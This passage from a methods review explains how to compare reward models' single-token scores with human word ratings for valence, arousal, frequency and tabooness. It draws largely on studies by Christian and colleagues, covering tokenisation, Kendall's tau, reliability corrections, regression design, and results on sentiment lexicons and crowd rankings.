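The English lists contain few taboo words. Janschewitz rated only 92, and the roughly 1,200 words in the survey by Reilly and colleagues include many ordinary ones. These are enough to estimate an overall correlation with reward scores, but they leave few words for separate analyses of sexual terms, insults and slurs, for which the correlation may well differ. Many expressions on such lists are phrases or compounds, which a reward model's vocabulary may not contain as single tokens.

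Some words are taboo in only one of their meanings. Roest and colleagues give the example of a Dutch word that can mean "cousin" or be used as a slur for a gay man. Raters who think of the relative give it a low taboo rating, and the average doesn't show that raters disagreed.

The English ratings by Janschewitz and by Reilly and colleagues came from students and online workers. People deeply offended by obscenity are unlikely to volunteer to rate hundreds of obscene words, and Sulpizio and colleagues warn that the public may find the words in their survey worse than the ratings suggest. This selection bias should affect the level of the ratings more than their order. Dutch women rated the taboo words as more taboo than men did (3.71 against 3.37), but men's and women's ratings correlated at .97 over the full list. Comparing ranks, which is appropriate for reward scores anyway, would largely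 avoid the problem.

Changes over time are harder to correct for, because they can change how words rank. Janschewitz's ratings are now 18 years old. Religious swearing has become more acceptable, particularly in English-speaking countries, and Reilly and colleagues think words such as "welfare" and "abortion" could become taboo. Insults can also spread quickly. "Shitgibbon" became popular on Twitter in February 2017 after a politician used it, though it had already appeared in a British music magazine and a television comedy. If the score from a reward model trained on recent preferences doesn't match an old taboo rating, the difference may reflect newer usage.

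## How to match reward scores to rated words

Comparing reward scores with word ratings requires a table that lists each word with its score and rating. Building this table is difficult because surveys list dictionary words, while a reward model scores tokens, and only as answers to a particular prompt. Some choices made in building the table can favour certain words before anyone calculates a correlation.

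### Scoring each token as a full answer

The procedure starts with the prompts. In 2026, Christian and colleagues expanded their original three questions to 54, half positive and half negative. Each half combines three adjectives ("best", "greatest" and "most good" in the positive half) with three endings ("ever", "of all time" and "in the world") and three ways of asking for a one-word answer.

In exhaustive token search, the researcher sets up a conversation for each prompt in which the user asks the question and the chatbot's entire answer is a single token. The reward model scores the conversation, and the researcher repeats this for every token in the vocabulary.

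Exhaustive search takes a lot of compute because every token needs its own run of the model for each prompt. Gemma's vocabulary has 256,128 tokens, according to *How does a Language-Specific Tokenizer affect LLMs?* (2025), so all 54 prompts would take nearly 14 million runs on one Gemma-based model. Christian and colleagues used the full set of prompts only on words from two dictionaries of values. Using it on the 13,915 words that Warriner and colleagues surveyed would take about 750,000 runs. Exhaustive search is worthwhile for finding the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens, such as program code that nobody would have thought to put on a list. A researcher who only wants to correlate reward scores with word ratings can skip most of the vocabulary.

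### Joining tokens to rated words

The next step is to reduce the variants of each word to one score. In R-Lla-3B, "freedom" scores 1.08 points higher than "love" but only 0.11 higher than "LOVE", so the choice of variant can change a result considerably. Leading spaces matter much less. The scores for "love" with and without a leading space are identical in R-Lla-3B and differ by 0.03 in R-Gem-2B.

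When Christian and colleagues compared "love" with "freedom" in language models, they averaged over all variants of capitalisation and spacing. In a long word list, averaging raises the scores of common words if a model gives higher scores to forms with capitals, because common words are more likely to have their own tokens in capitals. Using only lowercase forms avoids this, and also avoids merging different words, such as "aids" and "AIDS", which has a valence of 1.33 in the list by Warriner and colleagues.

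Inflected forms are harder to match. Warriner and colleagues left them out of their survey, assuming they share the emotional value of the dictionary form. But "killers", "massacres" and "murderers" are among R-Gem-2B's lowest-scoring tokens for the "greatest thing" prompt, and exact matching would drop all three. Giving them the ratings of "killer", "massacre" and "murderer" seems harmless. However, the same rule would give "blacks", another of R-Gem-2B's lowest-scoring tokens, the rating of "black", which most raters presumably took as a colour. The safest approach is to run the main analysis on exact matches, then add the inflected forms and see whether the result changes.

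Matching on the beginnings of words is worse. Christian and colleagues used several value dictionaries, one of which has entries such as "win*", where the asterisk stands for any ending. An automatic search for completions returned "winter" and "wing", so they wrote out plausible completions by hand. Vocabularies also contain word fragments such as "suic" and "genoc", which scored near the bottom in several models. Nobody has rated "suic", so it should not get the rating for "suicide".

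The direction of each scale is also worth checking. Warriner and colleagues' raters used 1 for excited and 9 for calm, but the published arousal ratings are reversed, so higher numbers mean more excited. *Machine individuality* (2026) had language models rate words using the original instructions, so it subtracted the models' arousal ratings from 10 before comparing them with the human ones. A researcher who gets this wrong will report an arousal effect with the wrong sign. Two words are enough to catch the error, since "insanity" should have a higher arousal rating than "calm".

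### Words that split into several tokens

An exhaustive token search scores a word only if the word is a single token in the vocabulary. Vocabularies consist mostly of character sequences that are common in text, so the missing words tend to be rare. In an example from *Words, Subwords, and Morphemes* (2023), a tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, kept "coverage" and "community" whole but split "relegates" into "releg" and "ates", and "fringes" into "fr" and "inges".

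*Krikri* (2025), a paper on a Greek language model, reports that Llama 3.1's tokenizer uses an average of 1.33 tokens per English word. That average comes from running text, where most words are common. A survey list counts each word once, whether it is "good" or "relegate", so the tokenizer probably splits a larger share of its entries. Requiring single tokens can exclude many fairly ordinary words too. Of the 162 nouns about personal achievement and relationships that Christian and colleagues took from one dictionary, only 82 were single lowercase tokens in both the Llama and Gemma vocabularies.

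This probably excludes many entries in taboo surveys but keeps the best-known swear words. "Fuck", "slut" and "cunt" are all single tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. A token search would therefore mainly test the taboo words people write most often, and could miss a penalty for obscure slurs.

Rare words tend to be rated as less pleasant, so losing them makes the remaining words more pleasant on average than the full list. If many of the most unpleasant words drop out, the range of valence also shrinks, which usually weakens a correlation.

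Reward models can score an answer of any length, so none of these limitations comes from the models themselves. In 2025, Christian and colleagues scored more than 7,000 names of things, people and concepts that averaged 2.1 words each, including "Freedom of the press". A researcher can do the same with a survey list by submitting each word as text and letting the tokenizer split it where necessary. This keeps every word, as well as the phrases in Mohammad's newer lexicon. The main disadvantage is that reward models often give higher scores to longer answers, so the analysis should include the number of tokens in each word. For a comparison with norms, this method seems clearly better than a token search.

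Whichever method researchers choose, they should report how many rated words each model's scores cover. They should also compare the average valence, arousal, frequency and tabooness of the words kept and lost, because a count does not show whether the lost words differ from the kept ones.

### Ranks and vocabularies of different sizes

Different models score on different scales, so researchers usually convert the scores to ranks. Ranks also limit the influence of a few extreme scores. All ten models that Christian and colleagues tested gave most tokens low scores and a few much higher ones. But ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores, which determines the predicted probability that a labeller would prefer one answer to another, so it is sensible to report an ordinary correlation as well.

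Ranks over the whole vocabulary are not comparable between models. In an invented example, a word outscores 100,000 of the 128,000 tokens in one model, which puts it at the 78th percentile. A second model gives those tokens the same scores, but its vocabulary also contains 128,000 foreign word fragments that all score below the word. In that model, the word outscores 228,000 of 256,000 tokens and is at the 89th percentile.

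A larger vocabulary also doesn't contain proportionally more English words. According to *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), Llama 3's developers added 27,744 entries to the 100,000 in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the text used to create them was an estimated 48.5% non-English and 30.2% code. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that developers usually build the vocabulary separately from the model, sometimes from different text, so some tokens may appear rarely or never in the model's training data. These tokens can cause erratic behaviour, and their reward scores probably mean little.

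The solution is to keep only the rated words and rank them from 1 upwards, using the same list for every model. The Llama and Gemma vocabularies share 85,517 tokens, about two-thirds of Llama's and one-third of Gemma's, and only some of these are English words. Scoring the rated words as text also avoids the restriction to shared tokens.

Different tokens can receive the same reward score. R-Gem-2B's lowest scores, for example, come in steps of one-sixteenth of a point, and six of the tokens at the bottom of its list scored exactly −9.5. Tied words usually get the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy.

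### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau compares two lists one pair of words at a time. A pair is concordant if both lists put the same word higher and discordant if they disagree. With $C$ concordant pairs, $D$ discordant pairs and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

In an invented example, four words are ranked from highest to lowest. Their order by valence rating is "love", "freedom", "bottle", "murder", and their order by reward score is "freedom", "love", "bottle", "murder". Four words make six pairs. Five pairs are in the same order in both rankings, and only "love" and "freedom" are reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or .67.

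The share of untied pairs that two lists put in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$, not $\tau$ itself. For example, a hypothetical tau of .29 means that the lists agree on the order of about 64.5% of untied pairs. Guessing would get half of them right, so this is modestly better than chance.

Tau is also usually smaller than an ordinary (Pearson) correlation for the same data. If the two variables jointly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a tau of .29 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about .44. Comparing one study's tau with another's Pearson correlation could therefore make equally strong relationships look very different. When many words have tied values, researchers use tau-b, which adjusts the denominator for ties.

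### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Random noise in either list pulls a correlation towards zero. Psychologists correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{rating}}}}.$$

Suppose that reward scores correlate with valence at .60 and have a reliability of .90 (both figures are invented). The published reliability of the valence ratings is .914, so the corrected correlation is .60/√(.90 × .914), or about .66. This estimates what the correlation would be without random noise. The formula is for Pearson correlations and is not valid for tau.

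A reward model normally returns the same score each time it receives the same text, but its scores can still be unreliable because a slight change to the prompt can change how the words rank. To measure reliability as survey researchers do with raters, a researcher can randomly split the 27 positive prompts into two halves, average each word's scores within each half and correlate the averages. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the reliability of the average over all 27 prompts.

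The same correction gives the highest correlation to expect when ratings are noisy. Even if reward scores followed true arousal exactly, their expected correlation with ratings of reliability .689 would be only √.689, or about .83. This assumes that .689 already includes the Spearman–Brown adjustment, but Warriner and colleagues don't say whether it does. If it doesn't, the reliability of the full average is about .82 and the limit is about .90.

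Noise in the ratings can't explain every weak arousal result. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) estimated valence and arousal from a language model's internal representations of words, rather than from reward scores. The estimates correlated with Mohammad's ratings at up to .71 for valence but only .23 for arousal, although both sets of ratings are highly reliable. The paper attributes the gap to arousal's dependence on context, which single words lack. That can be only part of the explanation, because the human raters also saw words without context and still agreed closely.

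A corrected correlation should always appear beside the observed one. The correction magnifies sampling error along with the correlation, and it does not adjust for differences between the questions given to people and those given to reward models.

### Holding word frequency constant

To check how much word frequency contributes to a correlation, researchers can use a partial correlation, which estimates the relationship between scores and valence among words of equal frequency. If $s$ is the reward score, $v$ valence and $f$ the logarithm of frequency, then

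$$r_{sv\cdot f} = \frac{r_{sv} - r_{sf}\,r_{vf}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sf}^2)(1-r_{vf}^2)}}.$$

Suppose scores correlate with valence at .50 and with frequency at .30. These numbers are invented, but the correlation of .18 between valence and frequency comes from the survey. The numerator is .50 − .30 × .18 = .446, the denominator is about .94, and the partial correlation is about .48, so controlling for frequency hardly changes the result. Holding valence constant lowers the correlation between scores and frequency from .30 to .25, so frequency would still be related to scores independently of valence.

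Researchers use the logarithm of word frequency because a few words are far more common than the rest. In the subtitles that Warriner and colleagues used, the median word on their list occurred 87 times and the most common 314,232 times. They had no frequency data for 152 words, which drop out of any analysis that includes frequency. Subtitle counts may also make taboo words look more familiar to a language model than they are, because people swear more in films than in most written text.

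### Why arousal needs a curved valence term

Arousal has a U-shaped relationship with valence, so controlling for valence with only a linear term can create a false arousal effect if the relationship between reward scores and valence is also curved. Christian and colleagues found such a curve when they used sentiment lexicons.

Imagine a reward model that ignores arousal completely. Under a positive prompt, it gives all unpleasant words the same score, while pleasant words score higher the more pleasant they are. If $v$ is valence measured from the midpoint of the scale, the score is proportional to

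$$\max(0, v) = \tfrac{1}{2}v + \tfrac{1}{2}|v|.$$

A regression that is linear in valence captures roughly the first term. The second term, $|v|$, is the distance from neutral, which is closely tied to arousal. If the regression also includes arousal, the arousal coefficient will absorb some of the effect of $|v|$, and the reward model will appear to favour high-arousal words.

A negative prompt doesn't expose the mistake. If the model distinguishes only between unpleasant words and gives the worst ones the highest scores, the score is proportional to $\max(0,-v) = -\tfrac{1}{2}v + \tfrac{1}{2}|v|$. The second term is the same as for the positive prompt, so the model again appears to favour exciting words. A researcher could easily mistake the agreement between the two prompts for strong evidence that it does.

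Adding squared valence to the regression removes most of this problem. Alternatively, the researcher can split valence at the midpoint and estimate separate slopes for pleasant and unpleasant words. Warriner and colleagues suggest that a break in the middle might describe the link between arousal and valence better than a smooth curve. Both versions are easy to fit, and an arousal effect that appears in only one of them is not convincing.

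### Testing tabooness last

A simple correlation between scores and tabooness does not show that a model penalises taboo words as such, because taboo words also tend to be unpleasant, exciting and rare. A researcher should first fit a regression with valence, arousal and frequency, then add tabooness and see how much the predictions improve. The result is the penalty beyond unpleasantness, excitement and rarity, which may be much smaller than the total difference in score between taboo and ordinary words.

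Noise in the arousal ratings makes this test less strict. In another invented example, a reward model gives lower scores to more arousing words, and tabooness has no effect of its own. True arousal correlates at −.40 with scores and .60 with tabooness, so scores and tabooness correlate at −.24 through arousal alone. Controlling for true arousal would reduce that correlation to zero. With arousal ratings whose reliability is .689, the two arousal correlations shrink to about −.33 and .50, and a partial correlation of −.09 remains. A small apparent taboo effect could therefore be due to arousal that the ratings failed to capture. The researcher can repeat the test with Mohammad's more reliable arousal ratings, although these come from a differently worded question.

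Far fewer words have tabooness ratings than valence ratings. The tabooness regression should still use only words that people have rated for tabooness, because giving every unrated word the lowest possible tabooness would treat unrated slurs as harmless.

### The full regression

For one reward model and one prompt, the regression is

$$s_w = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V_w + \beta_2 V_w^2 + \beta_3 A_w + \beta_4 F_w + \beta_5 T_w + \beta_6 N_w + \varepsilon_w.$$

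Here $s_w$ is the score or rank of word $w$, with higher numbers for better answers. $V_w$, $A_w$ and $T_w$ are its valence, arousal and tabooness, $F_w$ is the logarithm of its written frequency, and $N_w$ is its number of tokens. The error term $\varepsilon_w$ covers whatever the other terms don't predict. It helps to standardise every variable to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before squaring valence, so that the coefficients are in standard deviations.

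| Coefficient | Meaning when the other variables are held constant |
|---|---|
| $\beta_0$ | Predicted score of a word that is average on every variable; of little interest, because the zero point is arbitrary |
| $\beta_1$ | Slope of the score against valence, for words of average valence |
| $\beta_2$ | Curvature; if positive, the slope increases as words become more pleasant |
| $\beta_3$ | Change in score for a word one standard deviation more arousing |
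| $\beta_4$ | Change in score for a word one standard deviation more frequent, on the logarithmic scale |
| $\beta_5$ | Change in score for a word one standard deviation more taboo |
| $\beta_6$ | Change in score for a word one standard deviation longer in tokens; left out if every word is a single token |

The two valence coefficients have to be interpreted together, because the slope at valence $V$ is $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 V$. With invented values of .45 for $\beta_1$ and .08 for $\beta_2$, the slope is .61 for words one standard deviation more pleasant than average and .29 for words one standard deviation less pleasant. The same difference in valence would therefore change the predicted score more between pleasant words, such as "nice" and "wonderful", than between unpleasant ones, such as "bad" and "terrible".

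### Several prompts and several models

A reward model that penalizes taboo words as such should give a negative $\beta_5$ under both positive and negative prompts. If $\beta_5$ is negative under positive prompts but positive under negative ones, the model may be treating taboo words as bad things.

A more direct test uses the sum and the difference of each word's scores under the "best thing" and "worst thing" prompts. In 2025, Christian and colleagues ranked tokens by their "best thing" score minus their "worst thing" score. Words such as "joy" and "happiness" were at the top, and words such as "war" and "cancer" were at the bottom. When they added the two scores instead, swear words and slurs appeared near the bottom for several models. A researcher can run the regression on both quantities and should expect valence to predict mainly the difference. A general penalty for taboo words would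 lower the sum. Adding a constant to all the scores under one prompt doesn't change either ranking, but the researcher should standardise the scores within each prompt before combining them, in case one prompt spreads them more widely.

Averaging over many prompts also reduces the influence of odd phrasing, but the 27 positive prompts that Christian and colleagues wrote are all versions of one question. If "freedom" scores well partly because it is a conventional answer to questions about the greatest thing in the world, averaging over all 27 will not remove that bias.

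Results from one reward model may not hold for another, however many words the researcher tests. With 10,000 words, a correlation of .02 is statistically significant, but this shows only that the result would probably hold for similar words in the same model. To generalise to other reward models, the researcher has to estimate the coefficients for each model separately and check whether they agree. A mixed-effects regression with the results grouped by model, which Christian and colleagues used in 2026, can do both in one step. Ten models that have a lot in common provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. The ten in that study came from only five developers, and all were built on some version of Llama 3 or Gemma 2.

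## Reward scores compared with sentiment lexicons

No published study appears to have compared reward scores directly with the ratings by Warriner and colleagues, Mohammad's lexicon or a survey of taboo words. The closest work is by Christian and colleagues, who compared the scores of ten reward models with two sentiment lexicons, AFINN-111 and BING. AFINN ranks words much as the ANEW ratings do, so a similar result for valence norms is a reasonable but apparently untested guess.

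The ten models have between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. In January 2025, nine of them ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. The tenth, R-Gem-2B, ranked 31st and was the best model of its size. Christian and colleagues used the same ten models again in 2026, with dictionaries of value words instead of sentiment lexicons, so it is unclear whether the sentiment results hold for newer reward models.

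Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to three prompts, which asked for one word naming the best, the greatest or the worst thing ever. The table shows how many of the ten models produced each main result. The last two columns include only slopes that were significant at the 5% level.

| Prompt | Words with higher scores | Steeper slope among those words | Higher scores for frequent words | Same, with sentiment held constant |
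|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best thing | Positive | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing | Positive | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing | Negative | 5 | 7 | 8 |

### Most tokens score low

On the "greatest thing" prompt, every model gave most tokens fairly low scores and a small number much higher ones. Skewness measures this lopsidedness as the average cubed distance from the mean, in standard deviations. It is 0 for a symmetrical distribution such as a bell curve and 2 for an exponential distribution, which has a long tail on one side. Across the ten models, skewness ranged from 0.07 to 1.76. In R-Lla-3B, where it was 1.67, the top token ("freedom") scored 6.3 standard deviations above the mean and the bottom token 2.9 below it.

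Christian and colleagues suggest that a long upper tail may suit a reward model's purpose. Developers use the scores to train a chatbot to give the best answers, so distinctions among good answers matter more than distinctions among terrible ones.

A more mundane explanation is that most tokens aren't sensible answers to the prompt. A model's vocabulary is full of code and word fragments, and only a small minority of its entries could plausibly name the greatest thing ever. The scores were also skewed towards the high end on the "worst thing" prompt, which fits this explanation because few tokens are sensible answers to that prompt either.

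The vocabulary can't fully explain the skew, though. S-Gem-27B had a skewness of 0.88 and its successor, S-Gem-27B-v0.2, only 0.07, even though both have the same developer, base model and size, and the calculation used the same tokens. Something about how the developer trained the second version must have removed nearly all of the skew.

### Positive words score higher as the greatest thing

On the "greatest thing" prompt, scores rose with sentiment in both lexicons. This is hardly surprising, since a pleasant word is usually a better answer to that question than an unpleasant one. The more informative result concerns how steeply the scores rose. Christian and colleagues fitted separate lines for AFINN's positive words (+1 to +5) and its negative words (−5 to −1):

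$$s_w = \alpha_{+} + \beta_{+}a_w \;\; (a_w > 0), \qquad s_w = \alpha_{-} + \beta_{-}a_w \;\; (a_w < 0),$$

where $s_w$ is the reward score of word $w$ and $a_w$ its AFINN score. With invented slopes of 0.6 for positive words and 0.2 for negative ones, going from +1 to +4 would raise the predicted reward score by 1.8 points, while going from −4 to −1 would raise it by only 0.6.

The slope was steeper for positive words in eight of the ten models. A t-test on the ten differences between slopes gave t(9) = 2.6 (p ≈ .03), so the average difference was about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the differences. On the "best thing" prompt, which produced very similar scores, the slope was steeper for positive words in nine models.

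This is decent but not overwhelming evidence. If each model were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. The models are also not independent, since S-Gem-27B and S-Gem-27B-v0.2 are versions of the same product. If the slopes are in each model's own units, the models with the widest spread of scores had the most influence on the t-test. The variance of the scores was about 12 in S-Gem-27B and less than 0.001 in F-Lla-8B-v0.1.

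AFINN itself adds uncertainty. Because most of its words score +2 or −2, the few with more extreme scores largely determine each slope. Nielsen also lists several words that fall on opposite sides of neutral in AFINN and ANEW, including "aggressive", "silly", "alert" and "noisy", but there are too few of these to matter much.

BING only marks words as positive or negative, so it can't be used to calculate a slope, but the pattern is similar. On the "best" and "greatest" prompts, positive words generally scored higher than negative words, and their scores were more spread out. This agreement is useful because the two lexicons score words differently. But marking only polarity leaves out the strength of a word's sentiment. Nielsen thought this could explain why, in his test on tweets, the two lists he scored only as positive or negative had lower correlations with human judgements of mood (.37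 and .46) than AFINN (.56) and ANEW (.53).

The relationship between reward scores and sentiment has a consistent direction, but its strength is harder to judge because Christian and colleagues show the correlations and slopes for individual models only in graphs. Their code and scores are public, so another researcher could calculate the exact figures.

### The pattern reverses for the worst thing

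On the "worst thing" prompt, the correlation with AFINN became negative, and the slope was on average steeper among negative words than among positive words. The models were better at separating good answers from very good ones, whether the prompt called for positive or negative words.

The change in steepness is less certain than the change in direction. Only five of the ten models had the steeper slope among negative words, so the average result must depend on large differences in some models.

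Swear words may be part of the reason. AFINN rates strong obscenities among its most negative words, but they are not the best answers to the "worst thing" prompt, because a word like "fuck" is an exclamation, whereas "genocide" names something bad. If a model gives high scores to words for disasters and low scores to obscenities, the line fitted to the negative words will be flatter than if it scored both groups high. The positive prompts don't have this problem because both groups are poor answers to them. A researcher could test this explanation by removing the obscenities from AFINN and fitting the lines again.

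### Why best and worst are not mirror images

If the "worst" scores were simply the "best" scores turned upside down, the two would add up to the same total for every token:

$$r(\text{best}, w) + r(\text{worst}, w) = c.$$

A graph of one set of scores against the other would then be a straight line sloping downwards. Christian and colleagues' graph looks more like a funnel. Many tokens score badly on both prompts, some score well on one and badly on the other, and a thin tail scores well on both.

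Many tokens in this last group are noncommittal replies. When the researchers added the two scores, "subjective", "disputed", "debated" and "impossible" ranked near the top for several models, along with "depends".

The preference for such replies also appears in longer answers. Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring ones with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an optimisation method that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise an answer's score. Their prompt asked for the worst thing ever without requiring a one-word answer. The two highest-scoring results were garbled, and neither named a worst thing. One contained the phrase "no objectively worst thing ever", which is unsurprising because the search had started from a sentence with that meaning. The other search started from a row of meaningless x's and still produced "Never measurable, debated".

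Preference training probably contributes to this. For comparison, the researchers examined the probability that Google's Gemma language models assigned to each token as the first word of a reply. When they added each token's "best" and "worst" log probabilities, the top tokens were mostly ordinary openings such as "The", "I" and "That", and they report that evasive answers did not stand out. As a partial exception, "Difficult" and "Depends" are both in the top twenty for the largest Gemma 2 model trained to follow instructions, but not for the version without that training.

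Some other words with high totals are harder to explain. R-Gem-2B gave "sonder" a high score under both prompts. The writer John Koenig coined the word in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own, and it may look like a thoughtful answer to almost any big question. "Belgium" and "recursion" were near the top of R-Lla-8B's list, though no obvious reading of the question makes them good answers. "Love" also had a high total in several models, because its score as the best thing was high enough to outweigh its low score as the worst thing.

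Subtracting the "worst" score from the "best" score, instead of adding them, moves evasive answers down the list. Subtraction cancels whatever raises or lowers a token's score on both questions, such as being evasive or being a piece of code. For R-Lla-8B, the "greatest thing" list has "subjective" and "EXISTS" near the top, but the list for "best" minus "worst" starts with "pizza" and "laughing", followed by "bacon", "chocolate", "tacos" and "kittens". A token can rank high on the second list without being a good answer to the "best" question, as long as it is a much worse answer to the "worst" question.

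### Human framing effects and a plainer explanation

Christian and colleagues compare the change in slopes with a framing effect, in which people respond differently to the same choice depending on its wording. Their example comes from 1993 work by the psychologists Eldar Shafir, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky. People choose between two holidays. One has beautiful scenery but is expensive and takes a long time to reach, while the other has no striking advantages or drawbacks. People tend to pick the first holiday both when asked which they prefer and when asked which to cancel. Asking which they prefer seems to draw attention to good features, while asking which to cancel seems to draw attention to bad ones.

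Reward scores resemble the holiday choices in that they vary more among positive words when the question is positive and more among negative words when it is negative. The holiday choices are puzzling because there are only two holidays, so asking which one people prefer and which one they would cancel should produce opposite answers. The reward scores aren't puzzling in this way, because the answer to "What is the best thing ever?" doesn't determine the answer to "What is the worst thing ever?"

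A simpler explanation is that the scores reflect how well each word answers the prompt. "Murder" and "headache" are both wrong answers to the "best thing" prompt, so a labeller has little reason to prefer one over the other. For the "worst thing" prompt, "murder" is a much better answer than "headache". This explanation predicts both the direction of the scores and the change in steepness without assuming a human-like bias.

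A fairer test would copy the holiday experiment by describing both holidays in the prompt, asking either which one to keep or which one to cancel, and scoring the two possible answers each time. A reward model with a human-like framing effect would give the holiday with more extreme features the higher score under both questions. The existing results can't show this because they include no pair of prompts that frame the same choice in two ways.

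Labellers are normally asked to mark the better of two answers, and Christian and colleagues worry that this wording makes reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers. Developers need that sensitivity to prevent harmful replies. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, however, marking one answer as better produces the same training pair as marking the other as worse. The wording could therefore matter only if it changed the labellers' choices, as it did with the holidays.

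The "worst thing" results are also evidence against a general insensitivity to negative words, because the same models distinguished between negative words when these were suitable answers. If reward models are poor at ranking bad replies, a more likely cause is that their training data contain few pairs in which both answers are terrible. Developers could fix that by adding such pairs, without changing the question they ask labellers.

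### Frequent words tend to score higher

Christian and colleagues also tested whether more common English words receive higher scores. They used the logarithm of each word's frequency, taken from a list based on the British National Corpus, a large collection of written and spoken English. More frequent words scored significantly higher in all ten models on the "best thing" prompt, in eight on "greatest" and in seven on "worst".

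Common words tend to be pleasant, so sentiment could explain part of this effect. When the researchers held sentiment constant, the number of models with a significant effect fell from ten to two for "best" and to five for "greatest", but rose to eight for "worst". They conclude that the adjustment did not remove the effect, which is a generous reading of the result for "best".

The opposite changes make sense once the effect of sentiment is written out. Let $\beta_f$ be the true frequency slope, $\beta_s$ the sentiment slope and $\delta$ the amount by which sentiment rises with frequency. A regression that leaves out sentiment then gives a frequency slope of

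$$b = \beta_f + \beta_s\,\delta.$$

For a positive prompt, $\beta_s$ is positive, so leaving out sentiment overstates the effect of frequency. For the "worst thing" prompt, $\beta_s$ is negative, so leaving it out understates the effect. As an invented example, suppose the true frequency slope is .15 under both prompts and the sentiment slope is .50 or −.50, with all variables in standard deviations. If $\delta$ is .18, the correlation between valence and log frequency in the survey by Warriner and colleagues, the uncorrected slopes are .24 for "best" and .06 for "worst". Controlling for sentiment would bring both to .15. A modest preference for common words under every prompt would therefore produce changes in the directions that the researchers found.

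The counts are too rough to show much about the size of the effect. "Best" and "greatest" are almost the same question and produced very similar scores, but two models passed the significance test for one and five for the other, so many of the slopes were presumably close to the threshold. The controlled analysis probably also used far fewer words, because only words in a sentiment lexicon have a sentiment value. This would make a real effect harder to detect, which could account for some of the fall on the positive prompts.

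The researchers compare the result with the mere-exposure effect, which the psychologist Robert Zajonc described in 1968. People tend to like things more as they encounter them more often. If reward models had the same tendency, common words would get unfairly high scores.

The "worst thing" prompt is a problem for this comparison. People should be less willing to call something the worst thing ever if they like it more, so if exposure increases liking, common words should score lower under that prompt. With sentiment held constant, common words scored higher in eight of the ten models. The comparison works only if exposure makes a word a more acceptable answer to any question, which is not much like a person growing fond of something.

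Several other explanations fit at least as well.

- The reward model may keep some of its base model's expectations about which words are likely to come next. Christian and colleagues suggest this themselves and call it leakage. In 2026, Christian and colleagues found that base models' probabilities shared some of the reward models' preferences among value words, which makes leakage plausible but doesn't test it for frequency.
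- Labellers may reasonably prefer familiar words. "Happiness" is a clearer one-word answer than "felicity", even though they mean nearly the same thing. In that case, the higher score for the common word is what the labellers wanted. R-Gem-2B is an exception, since "felicity" was one of its highest-scoring tokens.
- A model sees rare words less often in training and may represent their meanings poorly. A rare word that would be an excellent answer could then get a mediocre score.
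- Frequent words may differ in other ways, such as being shorter, more general or more often nouns, and any of these could make them better answers.

Adding each word's probability under the base model to the regression would help to explain the effect of word frequency on reward scores. If the effect disappeared, leakage from the base model would be the best explanation. If it remained, a preference for plain words among labellers would be more likely. Researchers could test for that preference by replacing "happiness" with "felicity" in longer answers and asking people to choose between the two versions.

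### What a lexicon leaves out

Arousal could partly explain the steeper slopes, because strongly positive and strongly negative words tend to be exciting. A reward model that gave higher scores to exciting words would produce the pattern that Christian and colleagues found, with a steeper slope among positive words on the "best thing" prompt and among negative words on the "worst thing" prompt. AFINN has no arousal scores that could rule this explanation out. The exciting but ambiguous words that Nielsen left out, such as "surprise", would have been the most useful for separating excitement from pleasantness.

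AFINN can't separate tabooness from unpleasantness either, because it mixes obscenities with other very negative words. The swear words and slurs with low totals for "best" plus "worst" are better evidence of a penalty for taboo words, but they come only from the bottom of a list. They don't show how much a model's scores fall as tabooness rises, or whether these words scored low because they are taboo, rare or poor answers.

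A related result for language models suggests that arousal should be measured separately, because a single score can follow pleasantness fairly closely and miss most of what arousal ratings record. *VIBE* (2026), a benchmark for the emotional tone of what language models write about particular people or things, compared a single favourability score with separate scores for valence, arousal and dominance. Favourability correlated with valence at .76, but texts with similar favourability still differed in arousal and dominance, and more than 40% of the texts with nearly neutral valence had noticeable arousal or dominance. The arousal scores are rough, since they came from one automatic scorer and human annotators' own arousal scores correlated at only about .50. The evidence is also indirect, because *VIBE* measured favourability in texts rather than reward scores.

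## Where reward models and people disagree

Sentiment lexicons record how positive a word is, but not how people rank it against other things. Christian and colleagues therefore compared the scores from their ten reward models with rankings from EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose between things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. The scores and rankings agreed only moderately, and some of the largest differences concerned sex and the name of a racial group. In some models, the lowest-scoring tokens included the names of social groups as well as slurs and words for violence.

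### A crowd ranking of 7,530 things

EloEverything shows visitors two items at a time, such as "Bike lane" and "Sliced bread", each with a picture, and asks "Which do you rank higher?" Visitors can skip a pair or ask for more context. The site turns their choices into ratings with the Elo system, originally used to rank chess players. Each choice moves points from the losing item to the winning one, with more points moving when the result is unexpected. The usual Elo formula for predicting choices is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, so these ratings resemble reward scores more closely than valence ratings do.

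By January 2025, 12,515 users had made 1,805,124 choices. Christian and colleagues give the number of items as both 7,530 and 7,350, but only the larger figure fits their average of 479.4 pairings per item. Coverage is very uneven. "Evolution" had appeared in 3,195 pairs and the rapper Mac Miller in only six, so his rating is probably a poor measure of what people think of him.

The researchers gave each model the prompt "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" and had it score the name of every item as a complete answer. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. The average tau between a model and the volunteers was .29, with a range from .22 to .39, while the average between two models was .55. A typical model and the volunteers therefore put about 64% of pairs in the same order, and two typical models agreed on about 78%.

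The models' closer agreement with one another is not surprising, since they all answered the same question and have related base models. It is hard to say whether .29 is low, because Christian and colleagues had no data on individual users and so couldn't calculate a split-half reliability, which would show how well any model could do.

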